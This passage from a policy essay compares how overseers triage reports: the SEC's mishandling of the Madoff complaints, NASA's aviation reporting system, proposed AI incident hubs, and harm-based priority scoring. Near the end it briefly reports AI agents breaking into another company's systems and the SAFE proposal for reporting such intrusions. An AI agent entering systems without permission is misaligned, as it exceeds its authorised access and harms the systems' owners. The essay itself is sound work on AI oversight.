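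AI overseers will rarely have a source of records as good as DTC. The logs that show what a model did usually belong to the company that runs it, so a regulator that relies on them is in roughly the same position as the SEC in 1992, when it read Madoff's own copies of the records. A regulator that can test the model itself, as the EU's AI Office can, has something closer to an independent check. But the company may have replaced the model since the incident, and a test that finds nothing wrong doesn't prove that nothing happened. The SEC could have got a definite answer to its question by letter, but many questions about AI hazards can't be answered that way.

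### How the closed cases helped Madoff

The SEC's failed inquiries probably left investors worse off than if it had never looked. Madoff reassured hesitant investors by telling them that the agency had examined him. Kotz's team met people who had put more money in because they believed the SEC had checked him out.

The strength of Markopolos's complaint made the SEC's inaction more reassuring to one sophisticated hedge fund investor who had read it. He told Kotz he had been certain Madoff was not running a Ponzi scheme, because the SEC would have looked at the complaint carefully and could not have missed a fraud.

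An AI company could benefit in the same way if a regulator closed a serious report after hearing only the company's side. Kotz wanted the SEC to explain to the public what closing an investigation means and doesn't mean. Recording which allegations the staff had tested would also help. If the file had read "no front-running found; existence of trades not checked", Madoff would have had much more trouble using it, and the next team would have known what still needed checking.

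### Did the SEC just need more people?

The SEC was stretched. Khuzami and Walsh (2009) reported in *Testimony Concerning the SEC's Failure* that it had about 790 examination staff for roughly 11,300 investment advisers, 8,000 mutual funds and 5,000 broker-dealers. At another hearing, *Strengthening the SEC's Vital Enforcement Responsibilities*, held by the Senate Banking Committee, a senator cited a finding by Congress's auditors that a shortage of resources had undermined enforcement.

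Kotz saw the effects of limited capacity in the Madoff files. No branch chief was available to manage and support the junior staff on one examination. Another was making progress when the agency set it aside for a different matter. Supervisors worried about how many examinations they would complete that year, and told examiners who wanted to stay longer at Madoff's firm that their time was up.

Senator Richard Shelby argued that the SEC did not know how to use the information and resources it already had, so he did not think more money would fix the problem. When he asked Kotz, Kotz agreed that extra people would not solve it if they did not do the right things.

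The record mostly supports Shelby. Suh got the case because she had time for it. Two teams spent months on nearly identical examinations, so better communication would have freed one of them. The SEC already had replies from the institution that reported no activity in Madoff's account and from the NASD, which had found no options. Following up on either reply would have taken less work than the registration question did. Kotz said that many of the junior staff worked very hard, but in the wrong direction.

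A shortage of staff helps explain why supervisors kept the scope narrow and wanted to move on, and it may have made not sending the NASD letter seem like a sensible way to save effort. But outside experts hired by Kotz concluded, in a report published by the SEC, that examiners had made critical mistakes in nearly every aspect of their work on Madoff. Doubling the staff would not have prevented most of those mistakes.

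### Why noise is a poor explanation

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave a well-known alternative account of how institutions miss warnings. She argued that American officials had plenty of evidence about Japan's intentions before the attack of December 1941, but that it was mixed in with much more evidence pointing to other targets or to nothing. She called the useful evidence signals and the rest noise. The signals look obvious afterwards because everyone knows which ones they were.

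The SEC received a great deal of noise, but the complaint about Madoff was not lost in it. The complaint named the firm and the crime. By November 2005 it had reached an attorney who had time to work on it, and one of her managers had said that the alleged fraud was so big that they needed to look at it. Overseers should put their effort into filtering when noise is the main problem, but here a better filter would have sent the same complaint to the same attorney. OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account was similar in some ways, since software had flagged the account and people had read the messages.

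Wohlstetter also stressed that people interpret ambiguous evidence according to what they already expect, which fits the Madoff case better. SEC examiners who knew about brokerage saw possible front-running. Many private analysts who distrusted Madoff also suspected an offence other than a Ponzi scheme, and few SEC staff could believe that a man of his standing was running one.

Her warning about hindsight applies too. The SEC's files presumably contain other confident complaints about people who turned out to be honest. The Boston office had told the New York office that some of Markopolos's earlier tips had led to very good cases and others to nothing, and that he could be credulous about his sources. It was reasonable to start out unsure about him. But the SEC can still be criticized because its staff didn't complete a simple check that would have settled the matter, whatever they first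 believed.

### The repairs

After his investigation, Kotz made 21 recommendations for the enforcement division and 37 for the examination office, and both accepted them, according to *The Coming Overhaul of the SEC's Division of Enforcement* (2009). Compliance Week (2009) reported that his office would follow up on the 21 enforcement measures and report back to Congress.

In his Senate testimony, Kotz had listed the changes he was considering. Three of them apply directly to triage.

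He wanted the tip system to record why staff had or had not acted on a complaint, and who had made that decision. Keeping this record takes little work and lets people review old decisions. It also makes it awkward to close a file for lack of time, since somebody has to write down that reason and sign it.

He wanted someone with experience of the subject to review each complaint before the SEC decided to take no further action. An expert would then check the decision at which the SEC could miss a fraud. This would take a lot of specialists' time, because most complaints end in no action and a specialist would have to review all of them. It also depends on choosing the right specialist. In Madoff's case, a former trader would have qualified.

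Finally, he wanted staff to interview the source in depth whenever a complaint looked credible and compelling. An office has time for this only if few complaints meet that standard, so much still depends on the first reader's judgement. Markopolos's complaint would surely have qualified, and half a day with him might have shown the staff that they could check the volume of options. Anonymous informants are harder to interview, which limits this approach for AI reports from employees who are afraid to give their names.

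Kotz also proposed deadlines for vetting tips and yearly tests of the tip system. He wanted examiners to verify a sample of trades or balances with outside parties whenever someone made a specific allegation of fraud.

Khuzami and Walsh, who ran the SEC's enforcement and examination divisions, described changes already under way. Examiners now had to use third-party verification routinely. Supervisors would review every open case each quarter, and examiners got a hotline to a senior attorney they could call when a firm tried to obstruct them. The enforcement division was also setting up specialist units and a searchable list of staff expertise.

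The biggest change to triage was a new Office of Market Intelligence, which would collect tips, assess their risk, send them to the right people and monitor what happened. The agency also planned one central system for all its tips, so that software could find links that a person reading one complaint at a time would miss. The system, called the Tips, Complaints and Referrals database, went into use in 2011. It addresses the problem that nobody had looked at the complaints about Madoff together.

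According to the National Law Review, at least two attorneys now evaluate each tip. If it is specific, credible and timely, the office passes it to staff, who may be in a regional office or a specialist unit, for further analysis or investigation. The person who sent the tip should not expect updates.

### How the tip system copes today

In 2009, SEC officials said the agency received "hundreds of thousands" of tips, complaints and referrals a year, while Kotz told senators it received thousands. They were probably counting different things. Later figures are more consistent. The law firm Zuckerman Law reproduces an SEC statement that the agency received about 16,850 in fiscal year 2019 and more than 23,650 in 2020, a 40% increase. PolicyRisk's *SEC Refines Online System for Reporting Financial Tips* (2025) says the SEC now receives around 35,000 online reports a year, plus 170 on paper.

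The load can grow quickly, as it did during the pandemic. According to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Enforcement Division Releases Report; Fewer Actions in 2020 vs. 2019* (2020), the Office of Market Intelligence triaged about 16,000 tips between mid-March and the end of September 2020, 71% more than in the same period a year earlier. That was about 115 every working day. If two attorneys each spent 15 minutes on every tip, reading alone would have occupied about seven people full time. Fifteen minutes is long enough to recognise a detailed complaint and send it on, but not to follow a technical argument about options volumes. The current 35,000 tips a year is a higher weekly rate than during that surge.

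In fiscal 2020 the SEC opened 1,181 inquiries and investigations, or about one for every 20 tips. The share of tips that led to a case must be lower, since some cases begin in other ways. The agency brought 715 enforcement actions, down from 862 the year before, so a surge in tips doesn't necessarily lead to more enforcement. The drop doesn't show that triage was failing, because cases often take years and the pandemic disrupted work.

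In February 2021, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *The SEC Can Further Strengthen the Tips, Complaints, and Referrals Program* (2021) made five recommendations for improving the tip system. The review also revealed a problem at intake. Bloomberg Law's *Former SEC Ombudsman Misled Congress and IG, Probe Alleges* (2022) reported the inspector general's finding that the SEC's ombudsman, who helps the public deal with the agency, had told about 300 investors to file their fraud claims themselves, although the rules required her to log the claims in the system. Some of those investors may have given up, and staff cannot use a central database to find patterns in complaints that nobody entered. Examiners had created the same kind of gap in 2004 when they left Madoff out of their database.

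It is hard to say whether the new system would catch another Madoff. Two attorneys would now review a complaint like the one from 2005, staff could search earlier complaints, and examiners would have to verify assets with outsiders. Any one of these steps might have been enough. But the public figures cover only the tips the SEC receives and the cases it opens. To estimate how many serious tips its staff still close by mistake, someone would have to reinvestigate a sample of the closed files.

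## How aviation reads every voluntary report

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes confidential reports of mistakes, hazards and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else. It handles roughly three times as many reports as the SEC gets tips. Two people read each report, but ASRS staff don't investigate any of them. The space agency NASA runs the system, and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regulates aviation.

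The Aviation Safety Reporting System began after a warning failed to reach the people who needed it. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington. Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, puts the death toll at 92. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says that United's pilots heard about the near miss, but there was no system for telling pilots elsewhere.

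The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and brought in NASA to run it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, explains that the FAA knew its power to punish people would discourage them from using the programme.

### What a pilot gets for reporting

The FAA's side of the bargain appears in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The agency will not ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if all of these conditions hold:

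- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes flying through the corner of some controlled airspace in California by mistake. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message, and he thought the controller had cleared him to enter when the instruction was to stay out. Nothing happened, but the same confusion could kill someone on another day. His report gave him limited immunity and told NASA about a hazard it might not otherwise have heard about.

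NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name. The remaining reports are nearly all about hazards and minor incidents, which the AI laws in Europe and California mostly leave out.

### From the form to the alert

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff process a report:

1. The reporter sends in a form, usually online. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators have forms suited to their work.
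2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They put it in a broad category and decide how much more work it needs. If it describes a hazard that someone should fix, they can send an alert to whoever is in a position to fix it.
3. Staff combine reports about the same event into one record.
4. Analysts choose some reports for full processing, which means coding the details so that researchers can search for them.
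5. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up anything confusing.
6. Staff remove everything that could identify the reporter. They send back the strip of the form that carries the name, stamped with the date, as proof of filing.
7. After a final check, the coded report goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

Analysts have to call a reporter before NASA returns the identification strip, because afterwards NASA no longer knows whom to call. Confidential reports have an advantage over anonymous ones because an expert can ask questions for a short time. Destroying the originals protects reporters, but it also makes it harder to check later whether the first readers overlooked something.

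No one did step 3 for the complaints about Madoff. Two pilots and a controller may each have seen a different part of a near collision, and one record with all three accounts is much more useful than any single account.

Analysts choose reports for full processing based on their safety content and the regulator's interests. In 2021, according to Hooey, they fully processed every report about drones or hazardous materials, two subjects that FAA offices were studying. They also kept a watch list that included the Boeing 737 Max and GPS interference.

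The alerts often concern small, fixable problems. One led a publisher to correct an altitude on a chart from 2,000 feet to 3,000. Another prompted Los Angeles airport to enlarge a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. Lessons of wider interest go into a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, which quotes from the reports.

### A few minutes per report

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day. With two readers for each, that makes 816 readings a day.

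The budget gives a rough idea of how long analysts can spend on each report. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* projects about 126,000 ASRS reports a year and puts the labour cost of processing them at $2.84 million, or about $22.50 per report. If an hour of an analyst's time costs $90, which is only a guess, that pays for 15 minutes. Those minutes have to cover both readings, the coding, any phone calls, the removal of names, and all the alerts and newsletters.

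The time left for first readings depends on how many reports get full processing. The only overall figure comes from the news site InvestigateWest, which reported that staff fully processed 20% of reports. The article is undated, but it quotes a director who had left the post by 2021, so the figure is at least five years old. If the share is still 20% and full processing takes half an hour, it uses 6 of the 15 minutes on average, leaving each of the two readers about four and a half minutes. If it takes an hour, each reader gets a minute and a half.

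A few minutes are enough for a pilot's account of a confusing taxiway sign. They would not be enough for Markopolos's 30 red flags.

A fifth of the 2023 total would be about 21,000 reports. The other 85,000 would have received little more than two quick readings and a broad category. It is therefore true that aviation "reads every report", but most reports get less scrutiny than that phrase implies.

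Very few reports lead to an alert. Hooey gave a figure of 120 to 160 alerts and less urgent notices a year, which at 2023's volume would mean one for every 660 to 880 reports. More recent totals from NASA suggest that the rate has gone up:

| Period | Reports | Alerts and notices | Reports per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2023 | 928,282 | 1,556 | about 600 |
| January 2024 to early 2026 | roughly 230,000 | roughly 710 | about 325 |
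| February 2026 | 8,846 | 36 | about 250 |

The middle row is approximate because it is the difference between rounded running totals. It comes to a little over 300 alerts a year, about double the earlier average. Analysts may be finding more hazards, or they may have lowered the threshold for sending an alert.

Many reports that don't lead to an alert describe real mistakes that nobody needs to fix urgently, and some matter only in combination with other reports. After one pilot reported that an aircraft's wings had oscillated in light turbulence, the FAA looked for similar cases and found about 40.

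### Why it works, and what it leaves out

Reviewers can read every report partly because the reports are easy to read. They take about half an hour to write, and most come from professionals who describe their own work in a shared vocabulary. Airlines forward about 85% of them electronically from their own reporting systems.

Every analyst who reads the reports has at least 10 years' experience in a field such as flying, air traffic control or maintenance. When InvestigateWest described the system, about 10 part-time experts reviewed every report within three days.

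NASA saves the most by having no duty to investigate. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify or validate the reports. If a pilot blames a controller for the pilot's own mistake, the public database may contain only the pilot's version. NASA passes hazards to organisations that can investigate, and its budget doesn't include the hours those organisations spend.

The reports can't give reliable incident rates either. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent in 4,695 reports and mechanics sent 260, but that doesn't mean pilots run into 18 times as many problems. Pilots may have stronger reasons to report, or airlines may forward their reports more often. Charles Billings, who helped design the system, thought it was valuable for studying what people wrote rather than for counting events.

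NASA also cannot make anyone act on an alert, and bodies with that authority can fail too. According to the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, the FAA and the US Army had not adequately dealt with long-standing weaknesses in safety management around Washington's Reagan airport before the midair collision of January 2025.

NASA credits ASRS with contributing to several important changes, including a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit, but concedes that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented. The corrected charts and repainted markings are better evidence of its effect, though they show only that some hazards were fixed.

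### A regulator that sorts its own reports

New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) both reads reports and enforces aviation rules. Its triage team handles mandatory and voluntary reports. Staff first check whether a report is relevant and needs further assessment. They file some at this point without further action, but other teams can still search them for trends.

The team then ranks the rest by criteria such as the harm that occurred, the harm that could have occurred, and the number of barriers left to prevent an accident. The last criterion is useful for hazards. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and only the pharmacist's alertness saves the patient, that report should rank higher than one in which three separate checks would have caught the error.

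Each rank leads to a particular response:

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | The investigations team takes the case |
| 2 | Managers from several teams, such as licensing and inspection, decide together what to do and who should do it |
| 3 (lowest) | The CAA usually offers education or takes no action |

This solves the problem of an adviser that nobody has to obey, because the CAA can send a serious report straight to its own investigators. The drawback is that a pilot in New Zealand who admits a mistake is admitting it to the regulator, the same problem that led the FAA to bring in NASA.

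### Who would read the AI reports

Several organisations have proposed something like ASRS for AI. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wants Congress to set up a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at NIST, the standards agency with the backlog of software flaws. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) describes how the hub might handle confidentiality. The form would allow plenty of detail but require very little, and reporters could give their names only to the hub's staff.

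Finding readers would be harder than designing the form. ASRS can require its readers to have 10 years' experience, but chatbots like ChatGPT haven't existed that long. A hub would need people who have trained, tested or secured recent models, and for some reports it would also need a doctor or a power engineer. Many of the best-qualified people work for the companies the reports are about. A pool of part-time specialists, like the one InvestigateWest described, seems more realistic than a large permanent staff. Language models could also do some of the first reading, though one commenter on NASA's plans warned that automation would do harm unless it guaranteed anonymity.

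Reading every report might be affordable. OpenAI's child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 slightly outnumber the ASRS reports that NASA expects in a year. At NASA's labour cost per report, reading a full year of reports at that rate would cost under $6 million, though acting on them would cost far more.

Two of NASA's steps would need changes for AI reports. Staff can match aviation reports by flight, time and place, but an AI fault may affect thousands of users in separate conversations, so readers would have to match reports by model version and type of failure. Removing identities would also be harder because only a few companies build the most advanced models. If a report described an unusual test, the engineer's colleagues might easily guess who wrote it.

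### What immunity would cover

ASRS protects individuals mainly from losing a licence or paying a fine. AI engineers don't need a licence and are more likely to worry about being fired or sued for revealing company secrets, so immunity from a regulator's fines would do little for them. NASA's smaller system for railways may be a better model, because it is based on agreements between the regulator and individual railway companies. NASA mentions employment action among the penalties that the two systems' arrangements protect people from.

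Companies worry about fines and lawsuits. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes shielding developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, recommends trying such "safe harbor" arrangements, but also calls for mandatory reports of near misses and independent investigations of the serious ones. It notes that California officials said an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

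Some of the FAA's conditions could carry over to AI. A regulator might waive the fine for an unintended failure that a company reports within 10 days, but not for a crime or an event that caused serious harm. The requirement of five years without a violation would fit badly. A pilot can easily meet it, but a company with hundreds of millions of users might lose its eligibility almost at once.

Immunity may also give AI companies less reason to report than it gives pilots. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores noted that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft are doing without a report. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace may get caught anyway, so immunity is a good reason to report. When a model misbehaves inside a company, the company may be the only one that knows, and immunity is worth little to someone who doesn't expect to be caught. Outside monitoring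 or a separate way for employees to report would make silence riskier for the company.

### Who could host it

NASA suits its role because it understands aviation, has no power to punish pilots and doesn't belong to the airlines. NIST has some of the same advantages. ARI's memo cites NIST's National Vulnerability Database as a success, but the database had been backlogged for about a year when the memo came out. A hub at NIST would need its own staff and budget.

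In Europe, the AI Office both receives companies' incident reports and can fine those companies, so a European version of ASRS would need a different host. Whether in Europe or the United States, the host could promise confidentiality but not immunity. ASRS can offer immunity only because the FAA restricted its own use of the reports. An American hub could not stop the European Commission from fining a company, so each enforcer would have to agree to a similar restriction.

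The technology industry has proposed its own organization, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), to collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as an example. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the coalition behind SAFE has more than 120 members, including Nvidia and Cisco. If, for instance, a member's AI agent got into someone else's system without permission, the member would have to report it within four business days and preserve evidence, such as the agent's instructions and a record of its actions.

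Unlike ASRS, SAFE offers no formal legal protection, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina objects that this limit on governments leaves SAFE without a public, non-commercial host like NASA. He wants individual reports to stay confidential but the lessons to be public by default, because people outside the membership also build and use AI. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still lists SAFE as a request for comments.

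Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's system, and compared the software that records an agent's actions to a flight recorder. But flight recorders are used to investigate accidents, and ASRS doesn't investigate accidents. If SAFE's analysts examine the logs behind each report, they may learn much more than NASA's do, but they will need hours per report rather than minutes.

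## Ranking reports by expected harm

Even an office that reads every report, as NASA does, has to decide which ones to investigate first. The obvious rule is to start with the most severe. But a report of a terrible danger may be false, may concern something nobody can prevent, or may take so long to check that several smaller dangers go unexamined. A better priority score estimates how much harm an hour of investigation would avert:

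priority = (probability that the report is true × severity × chance that action helps) ÷ hours of work

Severity here means the harm that would follow if the report is true and nobody acts. The formula includes the chance that action helps because overseers can do almost nothing about the harm in some true reports. For example, an overseer can make a company fix its chatbot but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

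### Four reports and 40 hours

Suppose an investigator has 40 hours this week and four reports to choose from. The figures are invented, and severity is the number of people who would suffer serious harm.

| Report | Probability true | Severity | Chance action helps | Hours | Harm averted, on average | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An anonymous message says a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus | 0.1% | 10,000 | 50% | 40 | 5 | 0.13 |
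| A freely downloadable model helps stalkers find people's addresses | 50% | 300 | 10% | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |
| A medical chatbot gives wrong doses of a common drug | 80% | 20 | 90% | 10 | 14.4 | 1.44 |
| A companion app encourages self-harm when users write in Welsh | 90% | 5 | 90% | 2 | 4.05 | 2.03 |

An investigator who ranks by severity starts with the virus report and spends the whole week on it, averting harm to 5 people on average. Ranking by harm averted per hour reverses the order. The investigator then handles the other three reports in 32 hours, averting harm to about 33 people, and has 8 hours left.

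### Weak warnings of catastrophe

Ranking by severity puts the virus report first however weak its evidence is, so anyone could get a report to the top by describing a catastrophe. Ranking by the ratio makes the report's place depend almost entirely on a guess about whether it is true, and nobody can tell a 0.1% chance from a 2% chance after five minutes with an anonymous message. The report comes last at 0.1%, but it would come third at 1% and first at 2%.

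The investigator can use the 8 spare hours to improve that guess, for example by asking a biologist whether the message describes something feasible. Suppose this short check comes out positive for 90% of true reports and 5% of false ones. After a positive result, the probability that the report is true becomes:

(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%

After a positive result, a full investigation would avert harm to about 2.2 people per hour of work, more than investigating any of the other reports would. After a negative result, the probability falls to about 0.01%, and the investigator can set the report aside and record why. Only about one check in 20 would be positive, so most flimsy warnings would take 8 hours to handle instead of 40.

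An overseer might also want to give catastrophes extra weight, because a society can recover more easily from many small harms than from one enormous one. The overseer can do this by raising the severity figure, where colleagues can see and dispute the choice.

The ratio is less precise than it looks. If each of its four inputs is wrong by a factor of two, the result can be wrong by a factor of 16. Overseers can use it to rank a report that scores 2 above one that scores 0.1, but not to decide between reports that score 1.4 and 1.2.

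### Why multiplying 1-to-5 scores can mislead

A common shortcut is to rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. These ratings are ordinal, which means they put reports in order but don't measure how far apart they are. Multiplying them treats a 4 as twice a 2, when it might represent a hundred times the likelihood or severity.

Suppose each step up either scale is a tenfold increase. Likelihood then runs from 1 in 10,000 (a rating of 1) to near certainty (5), and severity runs from one person harmed (1) to 10,000 people harmed (5).

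| Report | Likelihood | Severity | Product | People harmed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak warning of a catastrophe | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Fairly weak warning of moderate harm | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Fairly weak warning of minor harm | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.1 |

The first two reports involve the same expected harm, but the second scores nearly twice as high. The third involves a tenth of the first's expected harm but still outranks it. Multiplying the ratings favours reports with two middling ratings over those with one very high and one very low rating, such as weak warnings of catastrophe.

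Staff should add the ratings on these scales, because each extra step is a tenfold increase. The sums are 6, 6 and 5, which rank the reports correctly. If the steps are uneven, adding also fails, and it is safer to write down rough probabilities and numbers of people.

Multiplying two ratings from 1 to 5 also produces many ties, because only 14 different products are possible. With 1,000 reports, there would be an average of about 70 per score. Something else, such as arrival date, then decides which of the tied reports get attention.

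### A simulated AI overseer

The closest thing to a test of ranking policies for AI reports is the simulation by Cebrian and colleagues. Their priority score is:

priority = log(1 + accessibility × damage)

Accessibility runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily someone could run into the problem or exploit it. Damage measures how bad the result could be. The score leaves out whether the report is true, whether acting on it would help and how much work that would take. The simulation assumes that every report is genuine and that processing one leads to a fix.

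The logarithm keeps individual reports in the same order, since a bigger product always has a bigger logarithm. But it can change which batch an office chooses if the office adds up scores. Two reports with products of 100 would together count for slightly more than one with a product of 10,000.

The researchers gave each of the three sources of reports different characteristics:

| Source | Reports a month | Average accessibility | Typical work per report | Damage scale | Damage tail (lower means more extreme cases) |
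|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 25 | 0.71 | 4.5 | 100 | 3 |
| Organised volunteers | 12 | 0.50 | 7.4 | 200 | 2 |
| Experts | 5 | 0.29 | 20 | 500 | 1.5 |

(An appendix to the paper gives the last two damage scales as 150 and 250.) Each run covers 15 months. The first three months are used to measure how much work arrives, and the office then gets enough capacity for half of it. The researchers ran each of four policies 100 times. Two policies ignore the content of reports, with one taking them in order of arrival and the other picking at random. The priority-based policy takes the highest scores first. The diversity-prioritised policy also uses the scores, but adjusts them to favour a mix of risk types.

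| Policy | Mean potential damage per processed report | Mean work per report | Damage per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority-based | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Diversity-prioritised | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |

The last column divides the first figure by the second. The priority-based policy's threefold advantage over first come, first served falls to about 2.4 times per unit of work, because the reports it handles take longer. In this simulation, the diversity policy, which covers a wider range of risks, did 18% worse than the priority-based one per report but only about 5% worse per unit of work.

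The work figures also suggest that the program doesn't quite follow the paper's description. In that description, the priority-based office chooses the batch of reports with the highest total score that fits its capacity. Such an office would favour quick reports, because it could fit more of them in. The simulated office processed slower reports than average, so it probably took the highest-scoring reports first, regardless of how much work they required.

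### Which results the assumptions produce

Some of the findings follow directly from the simulation's assumptions. Damage is part of the score, so an office that picks high-scoring reports will process reports with high damage. Experts do well under the priority-based policy because the researchers gave experts' reports a damage distribution with a much heavier tail. With the settings in the main text, an expert's report has about a 3% chance of a damage score above 5,000, while an ordinary user's has about a 1 in 125,000 chance. This difference may be realistic, but the simulation assumes it, so the results aren't evidence for it.

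The difference between random selection and first come, first served is probably due to chance, since neither policy takes the content of reports into account. With tails this heavy, a few very large values can change an average substantially.

The researchers also ran their method on WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. They took the 152,296 conversations identified as toxic and treated each one as a report. Software called Detoxify rated how insulting, threatening or obscene the language was, and they used its highest rating as the measure of damage. They used the number of turns in the conversation, up to ten, as a proxy for accessibility.

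This test shows that the method can sort a large, messy collection of real text, and that high scores still move to the front when damage has no extreme tail. It doesn't show that the highest scores belong to the most dangerous conversations, because nobody recorded which ones led to harm. The researchers cite earlier work in which toxicity ratings tracked human judgements of harm, but rude language is a poor guide to many AI hazards. A calm request for help with a poison would score close to zero for damage. Under their formula, ten turns of mild rudeness can also outrank a single vicious threat:

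- Ten turns with a toxicity of 0.2: accessibility 1 × damage 100 = 100
- One turn with a toxicity of 0.9: accessibility 0.1 × damage 450 = 45

The WildChat comparison covered only the priority-based and first-come policies. It provides no evidence about how people respond when an overseer ignores their reports, since none of the WildChat users had reported anything.

### When an overseer ignores some of its sources

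Cebrian and colleagues modelled that response separately. Each source has an incentive to report, which changes every month according to how many of its reports the office processes:

new incentive = old incentive × (1 + speed × (share processed − share expected))

Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary users expect the office to process half of their reports, but it processes a fifth, and the speed is 0.2. Their incentive falls by 6% a month and halves in about 11 months. It can't fall any further in the model, so the simulated sources report less but never stop completely, though real sources might.

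In a second loop, each type of risk becomes less common when the office processes reports about it and slowly returns when the office neglects it. With both loops running, experts' incentive to report rose, while the incentives of ordinary users and volunteers fell. Security and alignment problems became rarer, but problems with content moderation and user experience came back. Only ordinary users report those last two problems in the model, so an office that neglects these users also neglects both problems.

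A real overseer can easily miss this kind of neglect, because when users give up reporting a problem, the number of reports falls, and on a monthly chart that looks like progress. The speed of this effect is a guess, made without data on how quickly real reporters lose heart. But it is plausible that they do, especially where they never hear what happened to their reports.

One remedy is a quota. An office with 50 investigations a month could reserve 8 for sources and types of harm that its score usually ranks low, and take the highest-scoring reports within each group. If the reserved investigations avert half as much harm as average ones, the office averts about 8% less harm each month. The real loss should be smaller, because the quota displaces only the reports ranked 43rd to 50th. In return, the office learns about harms it would otherwise rarely examine, and some neglected reporters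 get an answer.

Quotas depend on categories, and a new kind of harm may not fit any of them. At least one reserved place should therefore go to reports that staff couldn't classify. Staff may still not review a particular report even if its type has a quota.

### Software flaws, where later attacks test the ranking

People who rank software flaws can check whether they were right, because each published flaw gets a number in a shared catalogue and security companies and government agencies record which ones attackers go on to use.

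By mid-November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new security flaws that year, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Loupia (2026) in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found first evidence of attacks on only 495 flaws in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that time, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The 1.4% share is close to the 1% of reports that are serious in the imaginary office with 1,000 reports a month.

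The surge in reports has made serious cases a smaller share of the total. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Flaws found with AI tools are no more likely to be dangerous than the rest. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* counted 1,061 such flaws, of which attackers had used 14, or 1.3%.

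Security teams use four main tools to decide what to fix first:

| Tool | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | How severe is the flaw in itself? | A score from 0 to 10 |
| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | How likely are attacks in the next 30 days? | A probability, updated daily |
| KEV (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities) Catalog | Have attackers already used it? | On the list or not |
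| SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) | What should this organisation do about it? | A decision, reached through a series of questions |

CVSS scores a flaw on how much damage an attack would do, how complicated it would be and what access the attacker would need first, but not on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, points out that a flaw scored 9.8 in obscure software can be less dangerous than one scored 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using.

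An entry in the KEV Catalog, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but CISA adds it only after attacks have started. The catalog is also short, with 1,513 flaws compared with 4,599 on VulnCheck's broader list, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026).

SSVC is a decision tree. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, developed it after criticising CVSS in 2018. One of its questions is whether attacks are under way, an attack has only been demonstrated, or neither. The answers lead to a decision instead of a number, so nobody has to multiply ratings. Someone still has to answer the questions, and *FORGE* (2026) cites a study in which language models exaggerated the danger and often disagreed with experts.

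In June 2026 CISA ordered federal agencies to use a similar method. The deadline for fixing a flaw depends on four questions: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Catalog, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or full control of the system (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). In the worst case, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

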